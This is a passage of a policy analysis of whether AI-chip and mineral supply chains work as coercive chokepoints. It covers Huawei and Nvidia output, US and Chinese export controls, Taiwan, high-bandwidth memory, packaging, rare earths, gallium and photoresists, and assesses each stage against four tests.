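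The size of the gap depends on how we compare chips. Analysts often convert them into equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. Somala and Bye rate the Ascend 950 at about half an H100, which makes a B300 worth about 3.5 H100s. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, rate the older Ascend 910C at 0.76 and the B300 at about 2.5. The two articles probably compare the chips at different numerical precisions. The second set of figures would reduce the total gap to about 13-fold, which is still very large.

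### Software as a switching cost

Most AI developers have built their programs on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform for its own chips. Small programs called kernels perform an AI model's heaviest calculations, and engineers tune them closely to a chip's memory and circuits. A company that changes chips has to rewrite and retune its kernels, then track down any differences in the results. CUDA also has a network effect, because each new user adds code and trained engineers that others can draw on.

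DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, has been doing much of this work for Huawei's Ascend chips. At the end of September 2026 it released Ascend versions of several of its programming tools. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, describe the relationship as a trade, because Huawei lacks a leading AI laboratory to prove its chips and DeepSeek can't buy the computing power it needs for its models. They consider Huawei's software already mature and think DeepSeek will probably rely mainly on Huawei by 2028, or even 2027.

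On 1 December DeepSeek published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend chips, as TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports. DeepSeek said the code was already serving large numbers of real users. The speeds given by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉* (2026) are high enough for a commercial service. With prompts averaging about 98,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), the typical wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and a single user then received about 138 tokens a second.

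Other Chinese companies can now copy this code, so DeepSeek has made it easier for all of them to leave Nvidia. But the code is for inference, meaning running a finished model. Training a leading model needs tens of thousands of chips working closely together, which is much harder to move to a new supplier. DeepSeek's release also doesn't increase the number of chips SMIC can make, so the software barrier seems to be falling faster than the manufacturing one.

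### How the American chip rules changed

The US government has changed its rules on AI chips so often that it is hard to tell their direction from any single rule. The table lists the main changes.

| Date | What BIS did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences for advanced AI chips, computers containing them and certain chipmaking equipment going to China |
| November 2023 | Redrew the performance limits and extended the licence requirement to Chinese-owned companies in other countries |
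| December 2024 | Added high-bandwidth memory and clarified its controls on software keys |
| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which it never enforced |
| January 2026 | Began to consider licences for chips like Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming refusal |
| November 2026 | Extended the controls to rented computing power and to five more countries, and withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule |

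The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the original 2022 rule. Nvidia had responded to the first limits by selling China versions of its chips with slower chip-to-chip connections, and the revision restricted those chips too. It also closed a gap for foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The bureau still had to explain this again in May 2026, when its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) stated that a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence wherever it is located.

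The January 2026 rule did the opposite. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its memory moves less than 6,500 gigabytes a second and its "total processing performance" is below 21,000. This score is the number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800 and qualifies, while a B300 scores far above the limit.

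The seller must also show that American customers won't have to wait longer for their chips and that foundries won't divert capacity from them. Its total shipments of the chip to China cannot exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States. If Nvidia sold a million H200s in the United States, it could sell up to 500,000 to China. An H200 has the same processing speed as an H100, so on Somala and Bye's figures, 500,000 H200s would equal about two-thirds of Huawei's 2026 output.

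The easier review applies only to exports from the United States, where an independent American laboratory must test samples first. If Nvidia applied to ship the same chip to China directly from Taiwan, the bureau would still presume refusal. A chip made abroad therefore has to pass through American territory to get the easier review, which gives the government physical as well as legal control over the sale.

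Fishman describes two camps behind these changes. Officials such as Secretary of State Marco Rubio favoured denial, with tighter limits to slow China's progress in AI, while the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wanted China "addicted" to American chips. Lutnick's approach could help with coercion later, since a customer that relies on American chips has more to lose from a cut-off. But one shipment can't serve both aims, because chips that create dependence also provide the computing power that Rubio's camp wants to withhold.

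A ban on selling to China costs Nvidia less than the value of the sales it loses there, because while AI chips are scarce it can sell many of the same chips to other buyers. The January conditions on American supply make sense only if chips sold to China might otherwise have gone to American buyers. If demand elsewhere fell, the ban would cost Nvidia more.

After a ban, the target's existing stock of AI chips also loses value faster than its existing lithography machines. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, notes that AI chips depreciate quickly as more efficient generations replace them. A DUV machine that China bought in 2024 can print chips for many years, but an AI chip bought that year is already well behind the newest ones.

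### Design software

Three companies dominate design software: Synopsys and Cadence, which are American, and Siemens EDA, a mainly American business with a German owner. *Artificial Intelligence* puts their combined market share at 74 per cent and gives the stage a concentration score of 2,030, the lowest of any chipmaking stage it scores. The figure of more than 95 per cent for American companies, which supported the case for American dominance in design, is presumably based on a different definition of the market. To lay out an advanced chip, a designer needs a complete set of tools that work together and that the foundry has approved, and neither figure shows whether that is possible without these three firms.

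Competing with established chip design software is difficult in large part because a rival program needs the foundry's approval. Before a designer can use a new manufacturing process, the foundry supplies files describing how its transistors behave and which shapes its machines can print. The foundry prepares and checks these files for particular programs, so a rival needs its cooperation as well as good code.

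A chip designer that loses software updates can usually carry on for a while, because its installed programs work until their licences expire and still support the same manufacturing processes. The harm grows when the designer wants to move to a newer process or finds an error that the supplier would normally fix. A government can bring the harm forward by controlling the software keys that unlock a program. The Bureau of Industry and Security's December 2024 rule clarified its controls on keys for items such as software tools. Refusing a key, like refusing to service a lithography machine, affects something the customer already has.

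China can get round restrictions on chip design software more easily than restrictions on EUV lithography. People can pirate software, but they can't copy a machine of 100,000 parts that way. Chinese companies such as Empyrean sell their own design programs, and in 2023 Huawei announced that it and its Chinese partners had developed tools for designing 14-nanometre and older chips. The best evidence is that Huawei has designed several generations of Ascend chips since 2019, when the United States began restricting its access to American design software.

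The restriction may still have hurt Huawei, which may have spent years and a great deal of money on replacements and whose designers still work with SMIC's older processes. China would probably miss the American tools more if it could manufacture the newest chips, but for now lithography limits Chinese chips before design software does. In 2025 the United States also suspended sales of design software to China and then restored them in a trade deal, so it has at least used this hub as leverage in negotiations.

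### Foundries under American rules

TSMC manufactures the leading processors of Nvidia, AMD and Google. *Artificial Intelligence* puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge production at 92 per cent, but that figure comes from a 2021 study. TSMC has since begun making 4-nanometre chips in Arizona, Samsung has introduced 3-nanometre chips in South Korea, and Intel has begun production in the United States with its own comparable process.

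Samsung and Intel are real alternatives to TSMC for an American designer, though moving a design to either means redoing much of the work. China gains nothing from them, because all three manufacturers use ASML's EUV machines and American equipment and have to follow America's foreign direct product rule. When China is the target, the number of advanced foundries hardly matters as long as the rule binds all of them.

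But a foundry can enforce the rule only if it knows whom it is working for. In 2024, four years after TSMC had stopped serving Huawei, analysts took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a die that TSMC had made, apparently for another Chinese design company. This problem is why certain advanced chips are presumed to be restricted AI processors unless the foundry can show otherwise. The November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also requires foundries to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers.

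### Can Taiwan use its own hub?

Taiwan hosts the hub, so it has the physical jurisdiction that Farrell and Newman require. It also has export laws, and in June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC to its own list of companies that need a permit to buy sensitive Taiwanese goods. This reinforced American policy, so it is weak evidence of what Taiwan could do alone.

A better test came that September, in a dispute with South Africa, which had pressed Taiwan to move its representative office out of the capital, Pretoria. Taiwan responded by announcing that exporters would need approval to sell many kinds of chips in South Africa. It suspended the measure within days, after South Africa asked for talks.

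Taiwan's measure led to talks, but Taiwan had little leverage over South Africa. South Africa has no large industry that needs TSMC's newest processors. It imports many of its chips inside finished phones and computers from other countries, and Taiwan has no equivalent of the foreign direct product rule that would let it restrict foreign-made products containing Taiwanese chips. Other countries also make many of the simpler chips. Since Taiwan withdrew the measure before it took effect, we can't measure how much it would have harmed either side.

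A threat against a large economy would fail for a different reason, which is that the country making the threat depends on its target. *Technological Chokepoints* (Sim, Smith and Kakkad, 2026) examines what limits the Netherlands in using ASML to pressure other countries, and most of its points apply to Taiwan. ASML has so few major customers that losing one of its main markets could ruin it. The Netherlands also depends on the United States for its security, so it can't treat sales of ASML's machines as a separate matter from its defence. TSMC similarly earns most of its revenue from American customers, and Taiwan relies on American weapons and support against China. If Taiwan stopped selling processors to the United States, it would badly hurt the American AI industry, but it would also endanger its own largest company and its defence.

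Sim and colleagues recommend that a middle power keep such a position as a deterrent, within a group of allies, and avoid using it routinely. Taiwan already benefits from something like this, because a Chinese invasion would probably stop TSMC's factories and damage economies everywhere, including China's. That may give other countries a reason to help defend the island. This deterrent works because the losses would be widely shared, whereas coercion with a hub requires them to fall mostly on the target. Each advanced factory that TSMC opens in Arizona slightly reduces the American share of the losses from an invasion.

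### Memory: three firms, two governments

Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI processors need: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. *Artificial Intelligence* gives the largest supplier about 57 per cent and the whole market a score of 4,174. From those two numbers we can work out that the others have about 22 and 21 per cent each:

57² + 22² + 21² = 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174

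If we add up the shares by country, South Korean firms have 78 or 79 per cent of the market and the score rises to about 6,600. If the two governments act as one, the score reaches 10,000. The market can therefore look moderately open or completely closed, depending on whether we count firms, countries or alliances.

The three suppliers of high-bandwidth memory act as one hub only if all three are willing to cut off the same customer. Otherwise, a customer excluded by two could still buy from the third, provided that company had spare capacity. The December 2024 rule placed high-bandwidth memory under American export controls, including much of what foreign companies make with American technology. Samsung and SK Hynix use American tools, so the United States doesn't need to rely entirely on South Korea's goodwill.

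South Korea still has more to lose, because both of its memory companies run large factories in China that make ordinary memory, and the Chinese government could retaliate against them. The South Korean government might tolerate a ban on one advanced product but oppose a wider ban, just as the Dutch government accepts the EUV ban but rejects the MATCH Act.

Huawei has also begun to work around this constraint with high-bandwidth memory of its own design, which it announced in 2025 for its Ascend 950 chips. DeepSeek's speed figures come from one version of that chip, the 950DT, so at least some of this memory now works in commercial service. It is much less clear how much of it China can make. Huawei needs memory for every processor it sells, so a shortage could limit its output even if SMIC made enough processor dies.

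### Packaging: a monopoly that China can avoid

*Artificial Intelligence* puts TSMC's share of advanced packaging at about 90 per cent and gives this stage a score of 8,100. But that share is for CoWoS, TSMC's own method, so a very high share is to be expected. Intel has a rival method, and specialist packaging firms can do some of the same work. The figure is a good measure of how much Nvidia relies on TSMC, but a poor measure of whether other firms could join a processor to its memory.

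China already packages processor dies together. Huawei's Ascend 910C contains two in one package, and the company plans packages with more or larger dies. Packaging doesn't need EUV machines, because the connections between dies are much coarser than the patterns inside them. Chinese packages may have more defects or slower connections, but the United States could hardly stop Huawei's production by closing TSMC's packaging lines to it.

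The hub matters more to the United States and its customers. In 2025 TSMC was still sending processors it had made in Arizona to Taiwan for packaging. A country that builds a factory for one stage of production can therefore remain just as dependent on other countries for the next.

### Smuggled, rented and home-made computing power

Chinese companies obtain restricted computing power mainly by buying smuggled American chips, renting American chips in foreign data centres, and buying Chinese chips.

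The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip and its share of the server needs about 1.5 kilowatts, this would be around a million chips. In November 2026, House Democrats asked for records of an investigation into chip diversion involving Nvidia and Singapore to find out whether officials had mishandled it, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports.

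Renting may provide as much computing power again. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ServerNews, cites a South China Morning Post estimate that Chinese companies would have remote access to the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million at the end of 2027. These figures date from October, before the November rule.

The table sets these amounts beside Huawei's and Nvidia's output. The ranges come from the two ways of rating the chips.

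| Source of computing power | Millions of H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Smuggled Nvidia chips in China, total so far | About 1, on the assumption of 1.5 kilowatts each |
| American chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, 2026 | About 1 |
| Huawei's production, 2026 | 0.75 to 1.1 |
| Nvidia's production, 2026 | 15 to 21 |

About two-thirds of the Chinese computing power in the table comes from American chips, though the figures are rough and leave out licensed American chips and other Chinese designers. The first two routes get around American law but still depend on the American hub, so the United States can still try to close them. Only domestic production avoids the hub, and even that relies on foreign chipmaking equipment.

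### Closing the rental route

Renting is the easiest route to close, because the chips stay with a data centre that wants to buy more of them. Under the November rule, existing suppliers that fail to get a licence in time could face "future export restrictions". The rule also includes a warning that the United States may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion or make it harder for them to buy AI chips. The rule exempts recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

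Morrison Foerster explains that the rule adds up the computing power of data centres that work together as one, so a company can't stay below the threshold by splitting a large system between connected buildings. A Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts from many unconnected data centres. If it rented the equivalent of 700 H100s, just under the limit of about 760, from each of 20 such centres, it would have the equivalent of 14,000. The chips would exchange data too slowly to be much use for training one large model, but they could run many copies of a finished one. This is probably why SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to move training to China and run their models overseas.

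SemiAnalysis also counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule, which suggests that it had an effect within weeks. Cloud and server companies lose this business, though some delayed contracts may be waiting for licences, which BIS will consider case by case.

### How much can China make itself?

Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in the first half of 2026, twice as many as a year earlier, according to *DeepSeek生产级推理落地 昇腾出货翻倍带动产业链上行* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site 中财网. That gave it 28 per cent of the Chinese market, which implies total sales of about two million accelerators in six months. To reach Somala and Bye's estimate for the year, Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 more in the second half. This is possible at its rate of growth, but the estimate is not cautious.

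Cottier and Bye estimated the computing power of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. They used satellite images to count and measure the cooling units on its roofs, and from these estimated that the computers in its four buildings, three of which were already operating, could use 286 megawatts. They combined this with Huawei's sales over time to estimate that the buildings held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, which together have the computing power of 81,000 H100s.

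This makes Horinger one of the largest AI data centres in China, yet it has about 7 per cent of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate for Horinger is uncertain, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, but even the top of that range is about an eighth of Colossus 2's computing power. China has plenty of electricity and land for data centres, so the comparison supports the view that it lacks chips.

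The shortage hasn't stopped Chinese companies from producing competitive models. Of the 164 leading models released in 2025 in the sample that *Artificial Intelligence* uses, Chinese organisations produced 79 and American ones 68. In July 2026 Chinese models accounted for about 66 per cent of use on OpenRouter, a service that lets customers choose between models. OpenRouter is only part of the market, and its customers may care more than most about price, but these figures count against treating computing power as a direct measure of success in AI. The United States has denied China a large amount of computing power but has achieved much less of what it hoped to gain by doing so.

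### What licences and location checks reveal

The chip rules also give the US government a modest panopticon effect. A company applying for a licence to sell H200s to China must tell the government how many it has sold at home and describe the buyer's security measures. It must also list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places, including companies whose parent company is based there. The government can learn who wants computing power and through whom they get it, even when it refuses the licence. The November rule also requires reports on sales to American-owned companies in the five newly restricted countries.

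This information covers mainly people who follow the rules. Smugglers don't apply for licences, and a buyer that expects refusal has little reason to describe its plans. Strict denial may therefore leave the government knowing less than conditional sales would.

Location checks could reach further. A trusted computer sends a chip a coded question that only that chip can answer, then times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives four milliseconds after the question was sent, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. A chip that answers a computer in Singapore this quickly cannot be in China. A slow reply is less informative, because network delays could explain it.

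In 2025, members of Congress proposed requiring some form of location check for AI chips. That July, China's internet regulator cited American calls for tracking when it summoned Nvidia to explain suspected security risks in a chip the company was selling in China. Customers who suspect that a chip could be used to monitor them have another reason to choose Huawei, so if the United States uses the hub to watch China, it could weaken its own ability to deny China chips.

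### The verdicts

The table applies the four tests with China as the target, except in the row for Taiwan acting alone.

| Stage | No route around it | Slow replacement | Unequal loss | Legal reach | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI processors | Partly, because of Huawei, smuggling and renting | Yes, Huawei is about four years behind | Yes, while chips are scarce elsewhere | Yes, though enforcement leaks | Largely meets the condition |
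| Design software | Partly, as China has older copies and its own tools | Yes, for the newest processes | Probably | Yes, including over software keys | Partly meets it |
| Leading-edge foundries, with the United States acting | Yes, for the most advanced chips | Yes, because of lithography | Yes | Yes, through American tools | Meets it |
| Leading-edge foundries, with Taiwan acting alone | Depends on the target | Yes, for the most advanced chips | No, against a large economy | Limited outside Taiwan | Does not reliably meet it |
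| High-bandwidth memory | Mostly, though Huawei has begun to use its own | Probably, for large quantities | Weaker for South Korea | Yes, through American tools | Largely meets it while the allies agree |
| Advanced packaging | No, as China packages its own chips | Only for the best methods | Probably | Yes, over TSMC | Does not meet it by itself |

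## Do the minerals and materials used in chips meet the condition?

China is the usual target of controls on chips and chipmaking machines, but is also the main supplier of several metals the industry needs. The table applies the four tests to those metals and to some materials from elsewhere. The target is the United States and its allies where China is the supplier, and China in the other rows.

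| Material and supplier | No route around it | Slow replacement | Unequal loss | Legal reach | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rare earths, China | Yes | Yes, many years | Yes | Yes, though untested abroad | Meets the condition |
| Light rare earths, China | Partly, as others mine and refine some | Several years | Yes, in a broad cut-off | As above | Largely meets it |
| Gallium, China | Yes, for now | Faster, as it is a by-product | Yes | Yes, with leaks | Meets it for a few years |
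| Germanium, China | Partly | Faster, as it is a by-product | Probably | Yes, with leaks | Partly meets it |
| Advanced photoresists, Japan | Mostly | Yes | Weaker, as China can retaliate | Limited outside Japan | Partly meets it |
| Silicon wafers, Japan | No | Yes | Weaker | Limited outside Japan | Does not meet it alone |
| Helium, United States or Qatar | No, for either alone | Yes | Depends on the target | Yes, at home | Does not meet it alone |
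| High-purity quartz, United States | Mostly | Probably | Probably | Yes | May meet it, but unused |
| Ordinary car chips, China | For weeks or months | Months | Yes, at first | Yes | Meets it briefly |

### Where the metals go

Rare earths are 17 chemically similar metals. An AI processor contains very little of them, but the equipment used to make and support it needs them. The motors that position wafers in a lithography machine use neodymium magnets, as do the hard drives in data centres. Yttrium coatings protect the inside of etching chambers, cerium oxide polishes wafers, and erbium amplifies signals in long optical fibres.

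IMF economists estimate that American chipmakers bought about $17 million of rare earths in 2017, or 0.09 per cent of their spending on inputs (Bogmans, Jerez-Osses and colleagues (2026), in *Macroeconomic Effects of Rare Earths Supply Chain Disruptions*). This small cost is a poor measure of the harm from losing the supply, as with the part that costs 2 in a machine that yields 100.

Gallium and germanium go into the chips themselves. Gallium compounds work well in power and radio chips and are also used in some of the lasers that carry data between servers. Chipmakers mix germanium with silicon in parts of advanced transistors, and fibre makers add it to the glass core of optical fibre. The US Geological Survey's *Methodology and Technical Input for the 2025 U.S. List of Critical Minerals* (2025) estimates that the chip industry would bear about 95 per cent of the American loss from a gallium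 disruption, but only 36 per cent of the loss from a germanium disruption.

### Mining is the easier part to replace

China's share of rare earths depends on the stage of production and on whether the metals are light, like neodymium, or heavy, like dysprosium and terbium. Bogmans and colleagues give these figures, which count ore from Myanmar as Chinese in the heavy column.

| Stage | China's share, light rare earths | China's share, heavy rare earths |
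|---|---|---|
| Mining | 58% | 98% |
| Separating the oxides | 88% | 97% |
| Refining into metal | 93% | 95% |

In 2010 China mined 97 per cent of the light rare earths, and other countries have expanded their mining considerably since then. But much of the new ore still went to Chinese plants for separation, so those plants were a hub for the network even as mining spread.

Separation is difficult because the elements behave alike. A plant dissolves the ore and mixes the solution with a liquid that takes up one element slightly more readily than its neighbours. One pass barely separates them, so the plant repeats this step hundreds of times. This uses a lot of energy, causes pollution and requires experience that few engineers outside China have. Klimek (2025) likewise places the important chokepoints in processing and in inputs such as magnets, and argues that securing raw materials is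 not enough.

The United States has a large rare-earth mine at Mountain Pass in California, but ChinaTalk's *China's Rare Earths Chokehold* explains that the mine cannot supply meaningful amounts of dysprosium or terbium, which magnet makers add to help magnets withstand high temperatures. More neodymium from California would therefore not replace the best Chinese magnets.

Gallium and germanium are almost always by-products of processing other materials. Refineries recover gallium while turning bauxite into alumina, the raw material for aluminium, and germanium comes mostly from zinc processing and coal ash. China produces almost all newly refined gallium and roughly 60 per cent of germanium. Many countries have suitable alumina refineries, but low Chinese prices gave their owners little reason to add the equipment needed to recover gallium.

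### Where the $3.4 billion and the $600 billion come from

In arguing that the losses were unequal, Fishman compared about $3.4 billion of Chinese export revenue with an American loss of more than $600 billion. The revenue figure is easy to reconstruct. Chinese customs recorded $488.8 million of rare-earth exports in 2024, according to VOA (2025), and Adamas Intelligence's *Record rare earth magnet exports from China in 2024* (2025) puts exports of magnets and magnet alloys at $2.86 billion. The total is $3.35 billion.

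But China earned that from the whole world, and a ban on the United States would put only part of it at risk, so Fishman understates his case on this side of the comparison. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Chinese Customs Data Reveal Deeper US Dependence on Chinese Rare Earths* reports that the United States received 22,600 tonnes of Chinese magnets between January 2023 and April 2026. That is about 6,800 tonnes a year, worth around $330 million at the average 2024 price.

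The American loss is much more doubtful. Fishman attributes the estimate, for a 30 per cent shortage of neodymium, to USGS researchers but does not name the study. Other estimates are far lower, including those from a USGS study, *Quantifying Potential Effects of China's Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* (Nassar, Shojaeddini and colleagues, 2024), and from modelling by the investment bank Macquarie, reported in *China's critical minerals curb has billion-dollar impact on US GDP*.

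| Source | Disruption | Loss of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Fishman | 30% of neodymium | 2.2%, over $600 billion |
| Bogmans and colleagues | 80% of all rare earths and magnets, within a year | 1.5%, roughly $450 billion |
| USGS, 2025 | All neodymium from China, for a year | $383 million |
| USGS, 2025 | All samarium from China, for a year | $4.5 billion |
| Nassar and colleagues | All gallium and germanium from China | $3.4 billion (range 1.7 to 9.0) |
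| Macquarie | Chinese controls on four rare earths and gallium | Over $1 billion a year |

The two neodymium figures differ by a factor of more than 1,500, although the USGS's 2025 study models a complete stop in Chinese supplies. Its method explains why its figure is so low. Suppose the United States imports 30 tonnes of a metal from China and all other countries produce 70. A Chinese ban removes 30 of the 100 tonnes available outside China. If other producers have spare capacity for 10 more, the shortage is 20 per cent. The price then rises until demand has fallen by the same amount:

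new price = old price × (1 − shortage)^(1/*ε*)

Here *ε* is the elasticity of demand, the percentage change in purchases when the price rises by 1 per cent. If *ε* is −0.5, a 20 per cent shortage raises the price by 56 per cent. The model then calculates which industries cut production and how much more the others pay.

American buyers in this model lose only 20 per cent of the metal because they can compete for what other countries produce. That would be much harder if Japan and Europe were also short of it. The model also disrupts one mineral at a time and combines all chemical forms of an element, so it may miss a shortage of finished magnets. On the other hand, it assumes that China can stop other countries from passing its metals on to the United States, which is optimistic about Chinese enforcement.

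More importantly, Fishman's 2.2 per cent estimate is probably far too high. A 30 per cent shortage would cost $600 billion only if industries that add about $2 trillion to the economy shrank by 30 per cent. Bogmans and colleagues find that American production exposed to *any* rare earth added $155 billion in 2017, so shutting all of it down would directly cost about a quarter of Fishman's total. Their model includes the knock-on effects on suppliers and customers, yet it produces a smaller loss than Fishman's from a much larger disruption.

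Their result also depends heavily on the assumption that firms can hardly replace rare earths with other inputs in the short run. They set the short-run elasticity of substitution between the two at 0.015, and this value accounts for 97 per cent of the difference between their short-run and long-run results. When firms have more than five years to adjust, the average loss across the six countries they study falls to 0.006 per cent of GDP.

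China still passes the test of unequal loss if it withholds many rare earths at once. Even the $4.5 billion loss that the USGS estimates for samarium, which falls mostly on makers of missiles and navigation instruments, is more than ten times China's yearly magnet sales to the United States. For neodymium alone, the estimated loss about equals those sales. China's advantage therefore comes from its control of the heavy rare earths and its ability to withhold several metals together.

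By May 2025, a month after the controls were introduced, Chinese magnet exports were about 70 per cent lower than a year earlier. The fall included magnets that the rules did not cover, and some foreign manufacturers ran short. Exports then recovered quickly. Over the year China exported 62,585 tonnes of rare earths, the most since at least 2014, according to Creamer Media's *China's 2025 rare earth exports hit highest since at least 2014* (2026). But heavy rare earths make up little of that weight, so the total is a poor measure of how much of them China exported. Bogmans and colleagues note that the price of yttrium in Europe rose by as much as 4,400 per cent during 2025.

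### How China built its legal reach

When China restricted rare earths to Japan in 2010, it relied on quotas and undeclared delays at its ports. The World Trade Organization later ruled against the quotas. China now has a system much more like the American one. Its Export Control Law took effect in December 2020 and gave the government a common legal basis for licences, lists of controlled goods and checks on the final user. Regulations in December 2024 let the Ministry of Commerce extend controls to some goods made abroad.

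The ministry has since used these powers repeatedly, then suspended some of the results.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| August 2023: licences for gallium and germanium | In force |
| December 2024: ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027, except for military users |
| April 2025: licences for seven rare earths, mostly heavy, and magnets containing them | In force |
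| October 2025: five more rare earths, processing technology and goods made abroad | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that the suspension of controls on gallium and germanium now runs until January, and AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports the same for the October rules. Both suspensions first ran for a year but have been extended by only two months, as part of the bargaining between the two governments. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) points out that the April 2025 licensing requirements, which cover dysprosium and terbium, stayed in force throughout. China can therefore tighten supplies of the most important heavy rare earths without ending the truce.

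CSIS's *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later* describes the October 2025 package as a foreign direct product rule that reached foreign goods with even trace amounts of Chinese rare earths, but the package copied two different American rules. One part resembled the American rule on content and covered certain foreign products if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of their value. A $10,000 motor would have met that threshold with $10 of these materials, whereas the usual American threshold would be more than $2,500. The other part was closer to the American direct product rule. It covered rare-earth products that foreign companies made with Chinese mining, refining or magnet technology, even if the products contained nothing Chinese.

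China also aimed the rules at advanced chips. The ministry was to decide case by case on materials for making processors at 14 nanometres or below, the most advanced memory, or the equipment that produces either. For example, a European equipment maker could have needed Chinese permission to use a magnet in a machine bound for Taiwan.

It is uncertain whether foreign firms would have obeyed China's October rules, because China suspended them before most of their foreign provisions took effect. A magnet maker that needs Chinese metal has the same reason to comply as a foundry that needs American tools. But a few grams of dysprosium inside a motor are much harder for a customs officer to identify than a lithography machine, and the metal's origin is harder still to establish. Some firms already seem to have evaded China's ban on sales to the United States, since American imports of antimony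 from Thailand and Mexico jumped after it began.

Domestic licensing alone is enough for China to single out one country or individual companies. In January 2026 it curbed exports to Japan of many goods with military uses, including heavy rare earths. The next month it put 20 Japanese companies, including Subaru, on a watch list because it could not verify who would use the goods, according to Global Times. Licensing also has a panopticon effect, because applicants have to give China information about their businesses. Foreign manufacturers complained in 2025 that officials wanted production details and customer lists, which would help China see where a future cut-off would do most damage.

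### How fast can other countries replace China?

China can raise its exports, push prices down and drive a new refinery out of business before its owners recover their investment. In July 2025 the US Defense Department tried to remove this risk for MP Materials, which owns Mountain Pass. It bought $400 million of the company's shares and guaranteed a price of $110 a kilogram for its neodymium and praseodymium for ten years. If the market price is $60, the government pays the other $50.

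MP Materials expects to be able to make 10,000 tonnes of magnets a year after it opens a second factory, planned for 2028. That would exceed the roughly 6,800 tonnes the United States now imports from China each year, not counting magnets inside imported cars, motors and electronics. Bogmans and colleagues argue that magnet factories face lower barriers than separation plants, noting that Japan, Europe and the United States already have magnet factories.

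Heavy rare earths will take longer. The Australian company Lynas began separating dysprosium and terbium in Malaysia in 2025, but in small amounts. China can also slow its rivals by withholding what they need to build refineries. CSIS notes that the October rules stopped skilled Chinese workers and proprietary technology from going to foreign projects.

Official and independent forecasts differ widely. The Treasury secretary's forecast of two years, which Fishman cites, looks possible for some magnets. Econofact's *Can the U.S. Reduce Its Reliance on Imported Rare Earth Elements?* predicts that building American processing capacity will take a decade or more. Participants in an Atlantic Council workshop on a Chinese ban also thought new capacity would take years, even with emergency powers. Japan's experience supports the longer estimates. It started financing Lynas soon after the 2010 dispute,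 and more than a decade later it still bought around 60 per cent of its rare earths from China, down from about 90 per cent.

New supplies of gallium should come more quickly. A refinery planned in Western Australia, with support from the Australian, Japanese and American governments, would produce about 100 tonnes a year. The United States uses only about 20 tonnes a year, excluding imports in finished wafers.

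Stockpiles could cover much of the gap, because the metals cost far less than the damage from losing them. On the IMF economists' figures, the ten American industries that bought the most rare earths and magnets spent about $384 million on them in 2017. Three years' supply would have cost a little over $1.1 billion at those prices. In February 2026 the US government announced a $12 billion minerals stockpile called Project Vault. Prices have risen since 2017, and buying so much would push them up further. China can also refuse licences to anyone it suspects of hoarding. Still, each extra month of supply in storage weakens the threat, since nearly all the estimated damage comes from the period before firms can adjust.

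### Photoresists, wafers, helium and quartz

Japanese companies make roughly 90 per cent of photoresists and almost all of those used in EUV machines. A chipmaker tunes its process to a particular photoresist and needs months to approve another. Photoresist also spoils, often within a year, so a chipmaker cannot store several years' supply, as it could with gallium. A cut-off would therefore harm chipmakers quickly.

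But Japan would have trouble using this against China. When Japan restricted exports to South Korea in 2019, a Japanese firm's plant in Belgium could still supply one of the targeted customers. China is also a large market for Japanese materials, and it could retaliate by restricting rare earths. Of the six countries in the IMF economists' model, Japan loses most from a rare-earth disruption, at 1.8 per cent of GDP. Joint action with the United States would help with legal reach, but Japan would still be exposed to Chinese retaliation.

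Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu and Sumco, have more than half the silicon wafer market. GlobalWafers in Taiwan, Siltronic in Germany and SK Siltron in South Korea are established rivals, so Japan would need the cooperation of at least three other governments to cut off a large customer.

Chip factories use helium to cool wafers, and in some steps nothing else works as well. The United States and Qatar are the largest producers, so neither can normally cut off a customer's supply alone. Qatar's helium is a by-product of its natural gas and leaves through the Strait of Hormuz, so Iran's closure of the strait threatened a material that Iran does not supply. South Korean chipmakers were exposed because they buy much of their helium from Qatar. In the USGS model, helium disruptions cause no loss of American GDP, as we would expect for a large producer.

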